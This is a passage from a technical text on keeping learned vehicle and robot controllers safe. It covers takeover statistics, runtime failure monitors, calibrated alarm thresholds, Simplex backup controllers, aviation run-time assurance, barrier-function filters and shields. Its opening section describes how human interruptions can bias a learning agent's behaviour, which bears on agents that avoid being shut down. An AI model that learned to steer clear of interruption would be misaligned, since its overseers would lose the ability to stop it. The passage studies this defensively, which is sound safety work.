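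Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, analyse how interruptions can change what a policy learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

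A learning method is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though no further interruptions will occur. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain assumptions because it values each action by the best action that could follow. Sarsa, a similar method, values each action by the one that actually follows, even if a person forced it. If a safety driver always steers back from the kerb, Sarsa's estimates will include the effect of that help, so driving towards the kerb may look harmless.

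The proof of safe interruptibility requires the learner to keep exploring forever, so some interruptions must fail to take effect during learning. No team could accept that in a vehicle's emergency stop. Safe interruptibility also solves only part of the problem, because a policy should learn from takeovers caused by its own errors and ignore the others. The "undo" task is an attempt to separate the two, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can also introduce bias. For example, if the safety driver deletes every run in which another car appears, the policy trains only on empty roads.

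### What fewer takeovers show

A falling takeover rate shows that a particular driver intervened less often on the runs the team chose. The policy may have improved, but the team needs separate evidence to rule out other explanations.

| Possible reason for fewer takeovers | Useful check |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer errors | Repeat the same staged hazards with the weights fixed |
| The safety driver waits longer | Compare the distance to the hazard at each takeover |
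| The runs have become easier | Count the pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars per kilometre |
| The policy avoids difficult manoeuvres | Record average speed, unnecessary stops and unfinished turns |

The Tianjin results show why the third check matters. After 40,000 steps of steady improvement, takeovers rose when the team made the traffic more complex.

Distance driven during training also can't count as a test of the final policy. The weights of the Twizy's controller changed after almost every training episode, so a series of policies drove the 195.5 m of training. Kendall and colleagues therefore ran separate tests without exploration noise or further learning.

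## Detecting at run time that the controller is failing

Takeover counts omit failures that the safety driver did not notice. A runtime monitor checks for failures several times a second and can trigger a response before a person can reach the brake. Monitors differ mainly in what they check.

| What the monitor watches | Typical signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD | Speed, position, rain, light level | An error in permitted conditions |
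| The inputs | How unfamiliar the camera image is | A wrong decision on a familiar image |
| The policy | Disagreement among models, or patterns in the network's internal features | A confident error |
| The outcome | Lack of progress, or a predicted collision | A hazard missing from the prediction |

### Checking the ODD

An ODD monitor doesn't need a learned model. It compares readings from a wheel sensor, a satellite receiver, a rain sensor and a light meter with the team's written limits. Choosing the margins is the difficult part. If the example vehicle's position estimate is accurate to within 3 m and the vehicle needs 8.6 m to stop from 30 km/h, the monitor must trigger a stop at least 11.6 m before the end of the approved road. If the rain sensor takes 10 s to register a shower, the vehicle travels 83 m in that time at a speed that the team approved only for a dry surface.

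Zheng and colleagues recommend stating the ODD, sensor quality and latency as assumptions of each learned component. When one of these assumptions no longer holds, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful result. The example vehicle's monitor should treat "unknown" as outside the ODD, because otherwise a failed rain sensor would look like dry weather. A person still has to check conditions that have no sensor, such as whether the gate is closed.

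### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

Random network distillation is a common way to score how unfamiliar an image is. Engineers take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to copy its output on images from successful runs. The second network copies the first accurately only on similar images, so the gap between their outputs serves as the score.

Other monitors estimate the policy's uncertainty. The human-gated DAgger experiments did this by measuring disagreement among several networks, though networks trained on the same examples may agree on a wrong answer. If the policy generates its actions partly at random, the monitor can instead sample several actions for one image and compare them.

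Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine an unfamiliarity score with a measure of action uncertainty. A robot's sampled actions can vary widely without indicating uncertainty, for example when it has good reasons to pass an obstacle on either side, so the researchers measure entropy, which stays low if the actions form a few tight groups. Their monitor adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

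The researchers calibrated the detector on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real-world tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. In tests that included altered objects and starting positions, it caught 91% of failures but wrongly flagged 35% of successful runs. On average, the alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks.

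### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures in vision-language-action models using the numbers inside the policy's network just before it produces an action. It reports that these numbers tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. A small network learns to recognise that region from successful and failed runs, and gives each run a failure score. On simulated tasks absent from its training, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision, whereas drawing ten actions instead of one made the two policies tested 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

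*SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driving. Its probe reads a frozen policy's internal features for other road users, the vehicle itself and the map. It computes a risk score for each feature as a weighted sum, then combines the scores so that a few high ones count more than they would in an average. The probe learns from the two seconds before each collision, red-light or stop-sign violation, or departure from the route.

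The data come from 220 simulated routes, of which 44 were kept for testing. The table gives the results for three driving policies, with thresholds fixed beforehand on other routes. The last column divides the mean warning by the share of failures caught.

| Driving policy | Failures caught | Normal frames flagged | Mean warning, misses counted as zero | Mean warning when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
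| DriveTransformer | 44% | 5.2% | 0.6 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 77% | 5.7% | 1.2 s | 1.5 s |
| VAD | 81% | 5.8% | 1.4 s | 1.7 s |

For a stationary obstacle at 30 km/h, the illustrative vehicle needs a warning 1.0 s before impact if the brakes respond automatically, and about 2.0 s before impact if a safety driver responds in 1.14 s. Warnings of this length could therefore help an automatic backup but would usually come too late for a person. Falsely flagged frames also add up to about three minutes per hour of normal driving.

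Simpler signals are sometimes better than the controller's internal features for detecting failures. On DriveTransformer, a check for abrupt changes in the vehicle's recent plans and controls caught 60% of failures while flagging 4.3% of normal frames.

### Watching progress and predicting outcomes

Some failures are easiest to recognise from what the robot achieves. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found three recurring patterns in failed runs: repeated grasps that achieve nothing, a nearly motionless gripper, and large movements without progress. A similar check on the example vehicle could flag a long stop on a clear road, but only after the vehicle had been stuck for a while.

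A monitor can act earlier if it predicts an action's consequences. The stopping condition h ≥ 0 does this with a formula. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models instead. A visual detector estimates the risk in the current image, and another network predicts how the detector's internal summary of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

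In one set of simulated tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left unflagged, was 77%. Its first alarm in failed runs came on average a third of the way through, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. The method of Römer and colleagues scored 81% on the same tasks, but its alarms came 81% of the way through, so it would have been less useful than ReAP if the robot needed time to recover.

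A runtime monitor that predicts further ahead can raise more false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that monitors with short prediction horizons react too late. As the horizon grew from one step to six, the share of good behaviour wrongly rejected rose from 1% to 11%, but at eight steps it was only 2%. The reported mission success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs, so a trade-off between late reactions and false alarms is plausible, but the best horizon is uncertain.

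### Setting an alarm threshold by conformal calibration

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from successful runs alone, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the example vehicle completes 19 good runs and the team records the highest unfamiliarity score in each. The two largest are 3.9 and 4.4. To limit false alarms to 10% of good runs, the team calculates (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 and uses the 18th-lowest score, 3.9, as the threshold. If the next good run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

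The 10% is an average over the calibration sets that the team might have collected. With only 19 runs, there is about one chance in 12 that the true false-alarm rate for the chosen threshold exceeds 20%. With ten runs, the method could not guarantee any rate below 1 in 11. The rate is per run, so at 40 runs an hour, 10% means four false alarms an hour. Because the method uses no failed runs, it guarantees nothing about the share of failures that the monitor will catch.

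The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities. Low sun can break this assumption. If it raised every score by 1.0, any run that would otherwise have peaked above 2.9 would trigger an alarm. If eight of the 19 calibration runs peaked above 2.9, the false-alarm rate would be around 40%. Retraining the policy can also break the assumption if the score depends on the policy's internal features.

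Römer and colleagues set nominal false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%. They got their best results with a threshold that varied over the run and had no formal guarantee, but it wrongly flagged 35% of successful runs. A threshold with a formal guarantee flagged 16%, still above the nominal rates, probably in part because the test conditions differed from those used for calibration. That threshold caught only 72% of failures.

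Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a detector of the SAFE type for such changes by adding runs with distracting objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The benefit depended on the policy. On a real robot running the π0 policy, the original detector scored 0.41 and the improved versions 0.45 to 0.58, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. With a related policy, π0-FAST, the full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. They acknowledge that the added data do not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

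### Why most alarms can be false

The F1 score for flagging every run implies that about 58% of the π0 test runs failed. Failures are much rarer in a vehicle that is nearly ready for the road, so a larger share of alarms would be false there, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose one second in 10,000 contains a failure, and a monitor flags 95% of those seconds and 1% of the others. In 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 100 false ones, which is 36 false alarms an hour. About one alarm in 106 is correct. If half of all seconds contained a failure, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

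For half of its alarms to be correct at the lower failure rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.01% of normal seconds, or one every three hours. Few published tests measure anything close to this. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 162 hours of everyday assisted and manual driving that include 1,793 driver takeovers. At one false alarm an hour, the best model detected 28% of upcoming takeovers. No model detected more than 2% when it had to predict the takeover before the driver began to act, without access to the driver's pedal and steering inputs.

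A takeover isn't necessarily a controller failure, since drivers also take over for convenience. But the drop from 28% to 2% suggests that a monitor trained on takeover data may learn to recognise a driver who is already stepping in, which doesn't help when the driver has missed the problem.

### Reducing false alarms and accepting delay

The simplest remedy, persistence, is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive seconds were independent, requiring two in a row would cut them from 36 an hour to 0.36. If each failure also lasted two seconds, the monitor would still catch 90% of failures, and nearly half of its alarms would be correct. But real false alarms cluster, because glare or an unusual shadow lasts more than a second. If half of them continued into the next second, 18 an hour would remain.

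Waiting another second at 30 km/h adds 8.3 m to the vehicle's stopping distance, nearly doubling it to 16.9 m. Checking ten times a second and requiring three alarms in a row adds only 0.2 s, or 1.7 m, but errors so close together are even more likely to share a cause. Römer and colleagues found that using a short window, rather than judging each moment separately, greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up scores from the whole run delayed the alarm much more.

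In a graded response, the vehicle starts slowing during the waiting time. On the first alarm, the example vehicle could slow gently at 2 m/s² for a second, then brake fully if the alarm continued. It would stop in 13.0 m instead of 16.9 m. A false alarm would cause a brief slowdown instead of an emergency stop, although 36 slowdowns an hour would still annoy passengers and surprise following drivers.

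The team can also require agreement from another sensor. If camera and radar checks each gave false alarms in 1% of seconds, independently, both would do so at once about every three hours. Waiting for a radar that updates ten times a second delays the alarm by up to 0.1 s, or 0.8 m of travel. But the monitor then misses any failure that only one sensor can detect. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm instead of requiring both, their monitor caught every failure, but the share of good runs it wrongly flagged rose from 35% to 95%. A sensible compromise is to require agreement for vague signs, such as an unfamiliar image, but let a radar reading of an obstacle within stopping distance trigger the brakes alone.

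### When monitor and controller fail together

The calculations so far assume that a monitor's chance of missing a policy's error does not depend on what caused the error. This assumption is often wrong when the monitor and the policy use the same camera.

Suppose the policy fails once in 10,000 seconds and the monitor misses 5% of failures at random. One failure then goes undetected every 56 hours. If glare causes a fifth of the policy's failures and also keeps the monitor from detecting them, the share missed rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%, or one undetected failure every 12 hours. Improving the monitor to catch 99% of the other failures extends that interval only to 13 hours. Adding a distance sensor instead, which catches 90% of the glare failures and no others, extends it to 46 hours.

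*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses one failure rate for the driving policy and its safety monitor combined. In its simulations, raising that rate tenfold increased the probability of a minor accident after 9,100 hours from about 0.1% to just over 1.2%. To estimate the combined rate, a team has to know how often the two fail at the same moment, which it cannot learn by testing each one separately.

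A monitor that shares the policy's camera can still detect some failures. Heavy glare, for example, may produce an image so unfamiliar that the monitor's score rises. A small bright patch that hides a pedestrian in an otherwise ordinary-looking image is more dangerous, because the score may stay low. Monitors that use the policy's internal features also miss anything the policy's network has discarded. ReAP's separate visual detector avoids this problem, but it would still miss anything the camera failed to record. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the value of using a learned world model to judge a policy depends on how independent the model is of the system it evaluates.

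### Testing a monitor before relying on it

The team should fix the policy's weights and the alarm threshold before the test, then test on runs that were not used to set either. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can change which monitor looks best. When Liang, Lou and colleagues chose thresholds on the test routes, SRP gave a longer average warning on DriveTransformer than the simpler check of plans and controls, but the simpler check gave the longer warning when they fixed the thresholds beforehand.

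The team has to stage failures to test the monitor, because real ones are too rare and dangerous to wait for. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (2023) staged them in a one-tenth-scale city by switching off parts of the vehicles' driving systems. On the private road, the team could delay the example vehicle's images, add an error to its steering or make the policy ignore a foam figure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of one kind of staged failure, the team would need 59 trials without a miss. That result would not cover failures the team didn't think to stage.

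Each trial also needs a record of when the failure began. *SAFE* trains its detector by labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part where the robot was still working normally. Ma and colleagues found that this can make alarms too early or too late. They labelled 15% of the runs on the training tasks frame by frame, choosing the runs their detector was least certain about. On new tasks, this clearly improved how well the detector identified failing moments for π0, but not for another policy, OpenVLA. For the example vehicle, the team should count an alarm as a success only if it comes early enough for the planned response, such as 1.0 s before impact for automatic braking at 30 km/h.

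The team needs to test for false alarms separately, in ordinary driving, with the monitor recording its alarms but disconnected from the brakes. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one per 10 hours, it needs 30 hours of driving without a false alarm, which is 1,200 runs of the private road at 10 km/h. The runs should cover the range of light and weather that the ODD allows, since a threshold that works at noon may not work at dusk.

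The camera shared by the policy and the monitor needs a separate test. The team can run the vehicle at walking pace toward a foam figure in the road and shine a lamp into the lens, with a safety driver ready to brake. If the policy keeps driving and the monitor raises no alarm, the vehicle needs another sensor before it drives near people.

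## Switching to a verified backup controller

An alarm is useful only if something reliable responds to it. In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller responds by taking over just before it would be too late for it to keep the vehicle safe.

### A way to replace software safely

The idea of switching to a verified backup controller comes from factories. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let engineers upgrade control software while a plant was running. The usual protection against failure was to run identical copies of the software and follow the majority, which works badly for upgrades. If only a minority of the copies have the new software, the others outvote them, and if a majority have it, a bug brings down the system.

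Sha and colleagues combined different programs that met the same safety requirements and placed a trusted safety unit between the new software and the machine. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control software, and the control never became worse than before.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and one slow but verified. A checker tests whether the fast program's output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the data instead. A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking its consequences and rejecting it only if it might lead to a state that the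 backup can't stabilise. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main flight control software was new, but the aircraft should stay within the limits of a second controller based on the well-understood control laws of the 747.

### The switching condition

Let R be the set of states from which the team has proved that the backup reaches its target without causing harm on the way. Control engineers call the states from which a controller settles at its target its region of attraction. For a backup that only brakes, the target is standstill. If f(x, u) is the state one decision after the vehicle takes action u in state x, the learned controller may keep control only if:

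f(x, u) is in R for every command u that it could give.

If the condition fails, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check established that the current state is in R, so the backup still works. A monitor that waited for the vehicle to leave R would switch one decision too late. The argument holds only if the vehicle starts in R, f is accurate and the backup is ready to act.

Suppose the illustrative vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 km/h (8.333 m/s). The monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². R contains the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, which is 8.6 m at this speed. In the worst case, the policy accelerates for one more step:

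- The vehicle covers 8.333 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.84 m.
- Its speed rises to 8.533 m/s.
- Stopping from that speed takes 8.533 × 0.2 + 8.533²/10 = 8.99 m.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller at about 9.8 m. If its threshold were 8.6 m, it could let the policy continue at 8.7 m. If the policy then accelerated for one step, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 12 km/h despite full braking.

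The calculation assumes that the motor stops pulling as soon as the backup takes over. If it kept accelerating the vehicle during the 0.2 s brake delay, the threshold would be 10.6 m. A monitor could instead check only the command the policy proposes. If that command holds the speed steady, the switch can wait until 9.4 m, but this relies on the vehicle carrying out the command exactly.

### Handing control back

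The simplest rule returns control to the learned policy as soon as the switching condition holds again. In the example, this would happen once the backup had slowed the vehicle to about 12 km/h, with the obstacle 2.4 m away. If the policy still commanded acceleration, the backup would have to take over again 0.1 s later, and the vehicle would stop right at the obstacle instead of 1.2 m short of it. Behind a slow cyclist, the gap keeps reopening, so the two controllers could alternate for as long as the policy commanded acceleration. This alternation, called chattering, makes the ride jerky and wears out the brakes and motor.

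The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues used it on an inverted pendulum balanced by a small neural network. They approximated the backup's region of attraction by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x holds the pendulum's angles and speeds and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. xᵀPx is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control below 0.1. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum has to move about two thirds of the way from the edge to balance before the backup returns control.

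After some switches, the learned controller should not regain control automatically. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that stops when an obstacle is very close, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the learned controller can drive again. The same rule would suit the example vehicle after a full stop, or after a second switch within a minute. Repeated switches suggest a persistent fault, which could cause harm each time the learned controller regains control.

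### Trials on a pendulum, a rover and a delivery robot

Nesti and colleagues ran the learned controller and the safety functions on one chip, where a supervising program kept them isolated from each other. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough, the backup controller caught it and later returned control to the learned one. The researchers note that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, as in the condition above. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. The omission caused no trouble in their experiments, but it means the proof doesn't cover the system they ran.

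The rover had no such mathematical region. Its monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as obstacles came closer, and then triggered a stop. The monitor used only lidar, while the camera fed the learned controller. In one run, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. In another, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still completed its 20 m course without a collision. They had chosen the slowing and stopping distances by experiment, and kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

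Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to let the learned controller operate in a larger region before the backup takes over. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. Whether the backup can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends, so the region from which it can do so on every bend is small. They computed a separate region for each range of curvature beforehand. While the robot is driving, the monitor combines only the regions for bends that the robot could meet before it has recovered.

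They also used two backups. The slower one can recover from more states, while the faster one usually recovers sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either could rescue the robot, and a recovery can start with one backup and finish with the other. In simulation, a backup took over when the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path, compared with 0.41 m for the better single backup, a modest gain of about 8%.

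In 4,000 simulated runs with injected steering faults, predicting one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit. The simulation used the same equations as the proof, which left out the real robot's wheel slip and delays. The results on the real robot were very different. The table gives the combined results of the tests on circular tracks.

| Prediction time | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Greatest distance from the path |
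|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Jäger and colleagues therefore found a safe prediction time by trial, and their proof does not cover that choice. At 95% confidence, 70 interventions without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. The team then had a behaviour-cloned policy drive the robot on an urban test track three times, with a prediction time of 0.6 s. The backup controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path.

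### A rule-based fallback in San Francisco

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to city traffic in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer then checked whether each planned path was physically possible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided the predicted positions of other road users. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path that passed, chosen from a set of candidates that included emergency stops.

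| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The 95% drop in collisions is impressive, but the simulated road users could brake to avoid the car, which probably lowered both collision figures. In the road test, the system drove just over 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, it would average 0.7 collisions over 150 miles, so the test was too short to confirm the improvement.

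Nobody had proved that the fallback would always work, so Vitelli and colleagues went too far in concluding that it allows even immature planners to be deployed safely. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and no fallback path left a comfortable distance between the two vehicles.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

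In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before flight that each component is sound. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function", including a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aviation checks.

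The standard distinguishes the predefined bounds, where safe operation ends, from the trigger threshold, where the backup has to take over. For the example vehicle, the bound is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 9.8 m. Crossing the threshold is part of normal operation, but crossing the bound means the whole arrangement has failed. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and should prevent chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between controllers.

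They must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (all states that some backup can handle) ∩ (all states in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour)

The aircraft may rely on run-time assurance only inside this set. The formula alone would allow a monitor and a backup that don't work together, so Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the working group, also require a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup at each point. They add that the monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance normally required for the complex function's job.

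Using a verified backup controller shifts the work of proving safety to parts that change less often. One aim of the 2021 edition of the ASTM standard is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little new approval work, which would help a team that retrains its policy every week. But ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

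The unverified component can be a person. F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and gives it back once the flight path is clear of terrain. A person can also be the backup, but people respond slowly. If the example vehicle's backup were a safety driver who took 2.72 s to respond, the switch would have to come about 31 m from the obstacle.

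### Proving that the backup works in traffic

The proof that braking prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle takes a few lines. In traffic, the obstacle moves, another driver may be following closely, and a full stop may be the wrong response. A backup controller that handles all of this might be as hard to verify as the learned controller.

One reply is to assume a maximum walking speed and a minimum following distance, prove only that the backup works under those assumptions, and drive only where they are realistic. This is plausible for a campus road at 30 km/h, but much less so for a busy junction, where a single driver can break the assumptions.

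The threshold also has to allow for measurement error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 m, the system in the example should switch at 10.8 m. No margin covers an obstacle that the sensor misses, which is one reason some researchers have extended Simplex from control to perception, as in *Perception Simplex*. Its successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), lets the learned and safety components cooperate on perception.

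### When the backup takes over too often

Every safety margin reduces the time the learned controller spends driving. If the example vehicle needed to predict 0.75 s ahead, as the delivery robot does, it would switch to the backup 18.4 m from a person. The policy in the earlier example normally starts to brake at 17.4 m, so the backup would take over before the policy responded. The vehicle would be safe, but it would brake hard for every pedestrian in its path, and the team would learn little about how the policy handles them.

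Better models of slip and delay would shorten the prediction time and so enlarge the usable region. Extra backups and context-dependent regions also help, though a second backup added little on the delivery robot. As with takeovers, the results measure the policy and the backup together, so a team should report how much of the time the backup drives, as Vitelli and colleagues did.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

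A vehicle can avoid collisions and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests this in a highway simulator by injecting faults into high-level commands, so that the vehicle skips a checkpoint, enters a restricted area or uses up its fuel budget. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, and the vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no safeguard. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible raised the completion rate to 73%.

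In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback activated but could not save the mission, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback could only slow down and follow its lane, so letting it also replan the route would probably have helped more than detecting problems earlier.

Adding mission rules to the safety monitor would make it larger and harder to verify. It is safer to put the mission check in a separate layer that can reject the policy's plans but can't stop the backup controller from braking. A fault in that layer might make the example vehicle miss a delivery, but it couldn't keep the vehicle moving towards a pedestrian.

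## Correcting or blocking unsafe actions: safety filters and shields

A safety filter changes only the part of a command that needs correcting, whereas a backup controller takes over both steering and speed even if only one of them is wrong. For continuous commands such as acceleration, engineers can write the filter as an inequality. For choices from a short list, such as "slow down" or "hold speed", they can compute a shield, which works much like a lookup table.

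### A filter for the brakes

Without the machine delay, the stopping margin h defined earlier becomes:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Let u be the acceleration, negative when braking. The gap d shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so:

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

To keep h from becoming negative, it is enough to stop it falling once it reaches zero. A filter that did only this would wait until the last moment and then brake fully. A filter that never let h fall would be useless, because the vehicle could not approach anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between these extremes. In its simplest form it is:

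dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more slowly as it shrinks. The positive number α sets the pace. If some action can always satisfy the condition, h is a control barrier function. Substituting the expression for dh/dt and rearranging gives the rule for the example vehicle:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 30 km/h and 20 m from the obstacle, h is 13.1 m. With α at 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is 5 × (0.5 × 13.1/8.33 − 1), or −1.1 m/s². The filter does not change the command if the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², but brakes at 1.1 m/s² if the policy proposes holding the speed. A filter of this kind takes the lower of the proposed acceleration and the limit, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) shows for car following. When steering is included, the filter has to search at every step for the permitted command nearest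 to the proposed one.

The rule never requires harder braking than the vehicle can manage, because the limit is exactly −b when h is zero. Other margins lack this property. For example, one that Molnar and colleagues study keeps the vehicle behind the one in front by at least 1 m plus the distance it travels in 1.67 s at its current speed. At 15 m/s, with the vehicle in front stationary, that rule can require braking at 9 m/s², nearly twice what the example vehicle can manage.

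If the filter accounts for the machine delay by using the vehicle's predicted position 0.2 s ahead, the required braking at 20 m rises from 1.1 to 1.6 m/s².

### Choosing how early to intervene

The value of α determines how early and how hard the filter brakes. The table is for a policy that tries to hold 30 km/h all the way to the obstacle, again with no delay.

| α (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to brake | Hardest braking it demands |
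|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.6 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 11.1 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| Very large | 6.9 m | 5 m/s² |

The policy in the earlier example normally starts braking at 2 m/s² when the vehicle is 17.4 m from a person. With α at 0.5, the filter would act before the policy at every encounter. With α at 2, it would not intervene until the vehicle was a metre from the person and had slowed to about 7 km/h, but if the policy failed, the filter would have to brake twice as hard.

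Near the obstacle, the rule permits a speed of roughly αd, so the vehicle could creep forward until it almost touched the obstacle. Subtracting a fixed distance from h prevents this.

### Finding the safe set without a formula

The formula for h is simple because braking in a straight line is simple. With steering, tyre slip and moving traffic, engineers usually have to compute the safe set numerically. Reachability analysis does this by working backwards from failure. If g(x) is the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the method looks for a function V that satisfies:

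V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin the vehicle will have from now on if it acts as well as it can. For straight-line braking, V equals h. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities needed to describe the system. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues note that the standard grid methods can handle about six continuous quantities. With 100 values for each, the grid has a trillion points. For a simulated racing car described by 133 numbers, they instead trained a neural network for more than three weeks to approximate the function. A learned approximation can be very useful, but it no longer proves that the set is safe.

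A predictive filter avoids computing the whole set. In one common version, it simulates the policy's next action followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. If that path is safe, the vehicle takes the action and the filter stores the manoeuvre. If not, the vehicle follows the manoeuvre stored at the previous step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that can also modify the proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three related designs by the states in which each lets the policy's action through unchanged.

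A car can stay within safety limits and still drive badly, for example by weaving from side to side in its lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a requirement that the vehicle settle onto its intended path.

### Building a shield

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing. Its software may be too complex to verify, but its critical rules are short. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A small added circuit can enforce those rules and otherwise pass on the controller's output unchanged, so engineers need to certify only the circuit.

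Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learned policies. Their construction has five steps:

1. Write the safety rule in formal logic.
2. Build a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.
3. Combine the rule and the model into a game, in which the environment tries to force a violation.
4. Find the winning states, from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the environment does.
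5. In each winning state, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit came from solving a game with 602 states and was not written into the rules.

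### A small grid solved by hand

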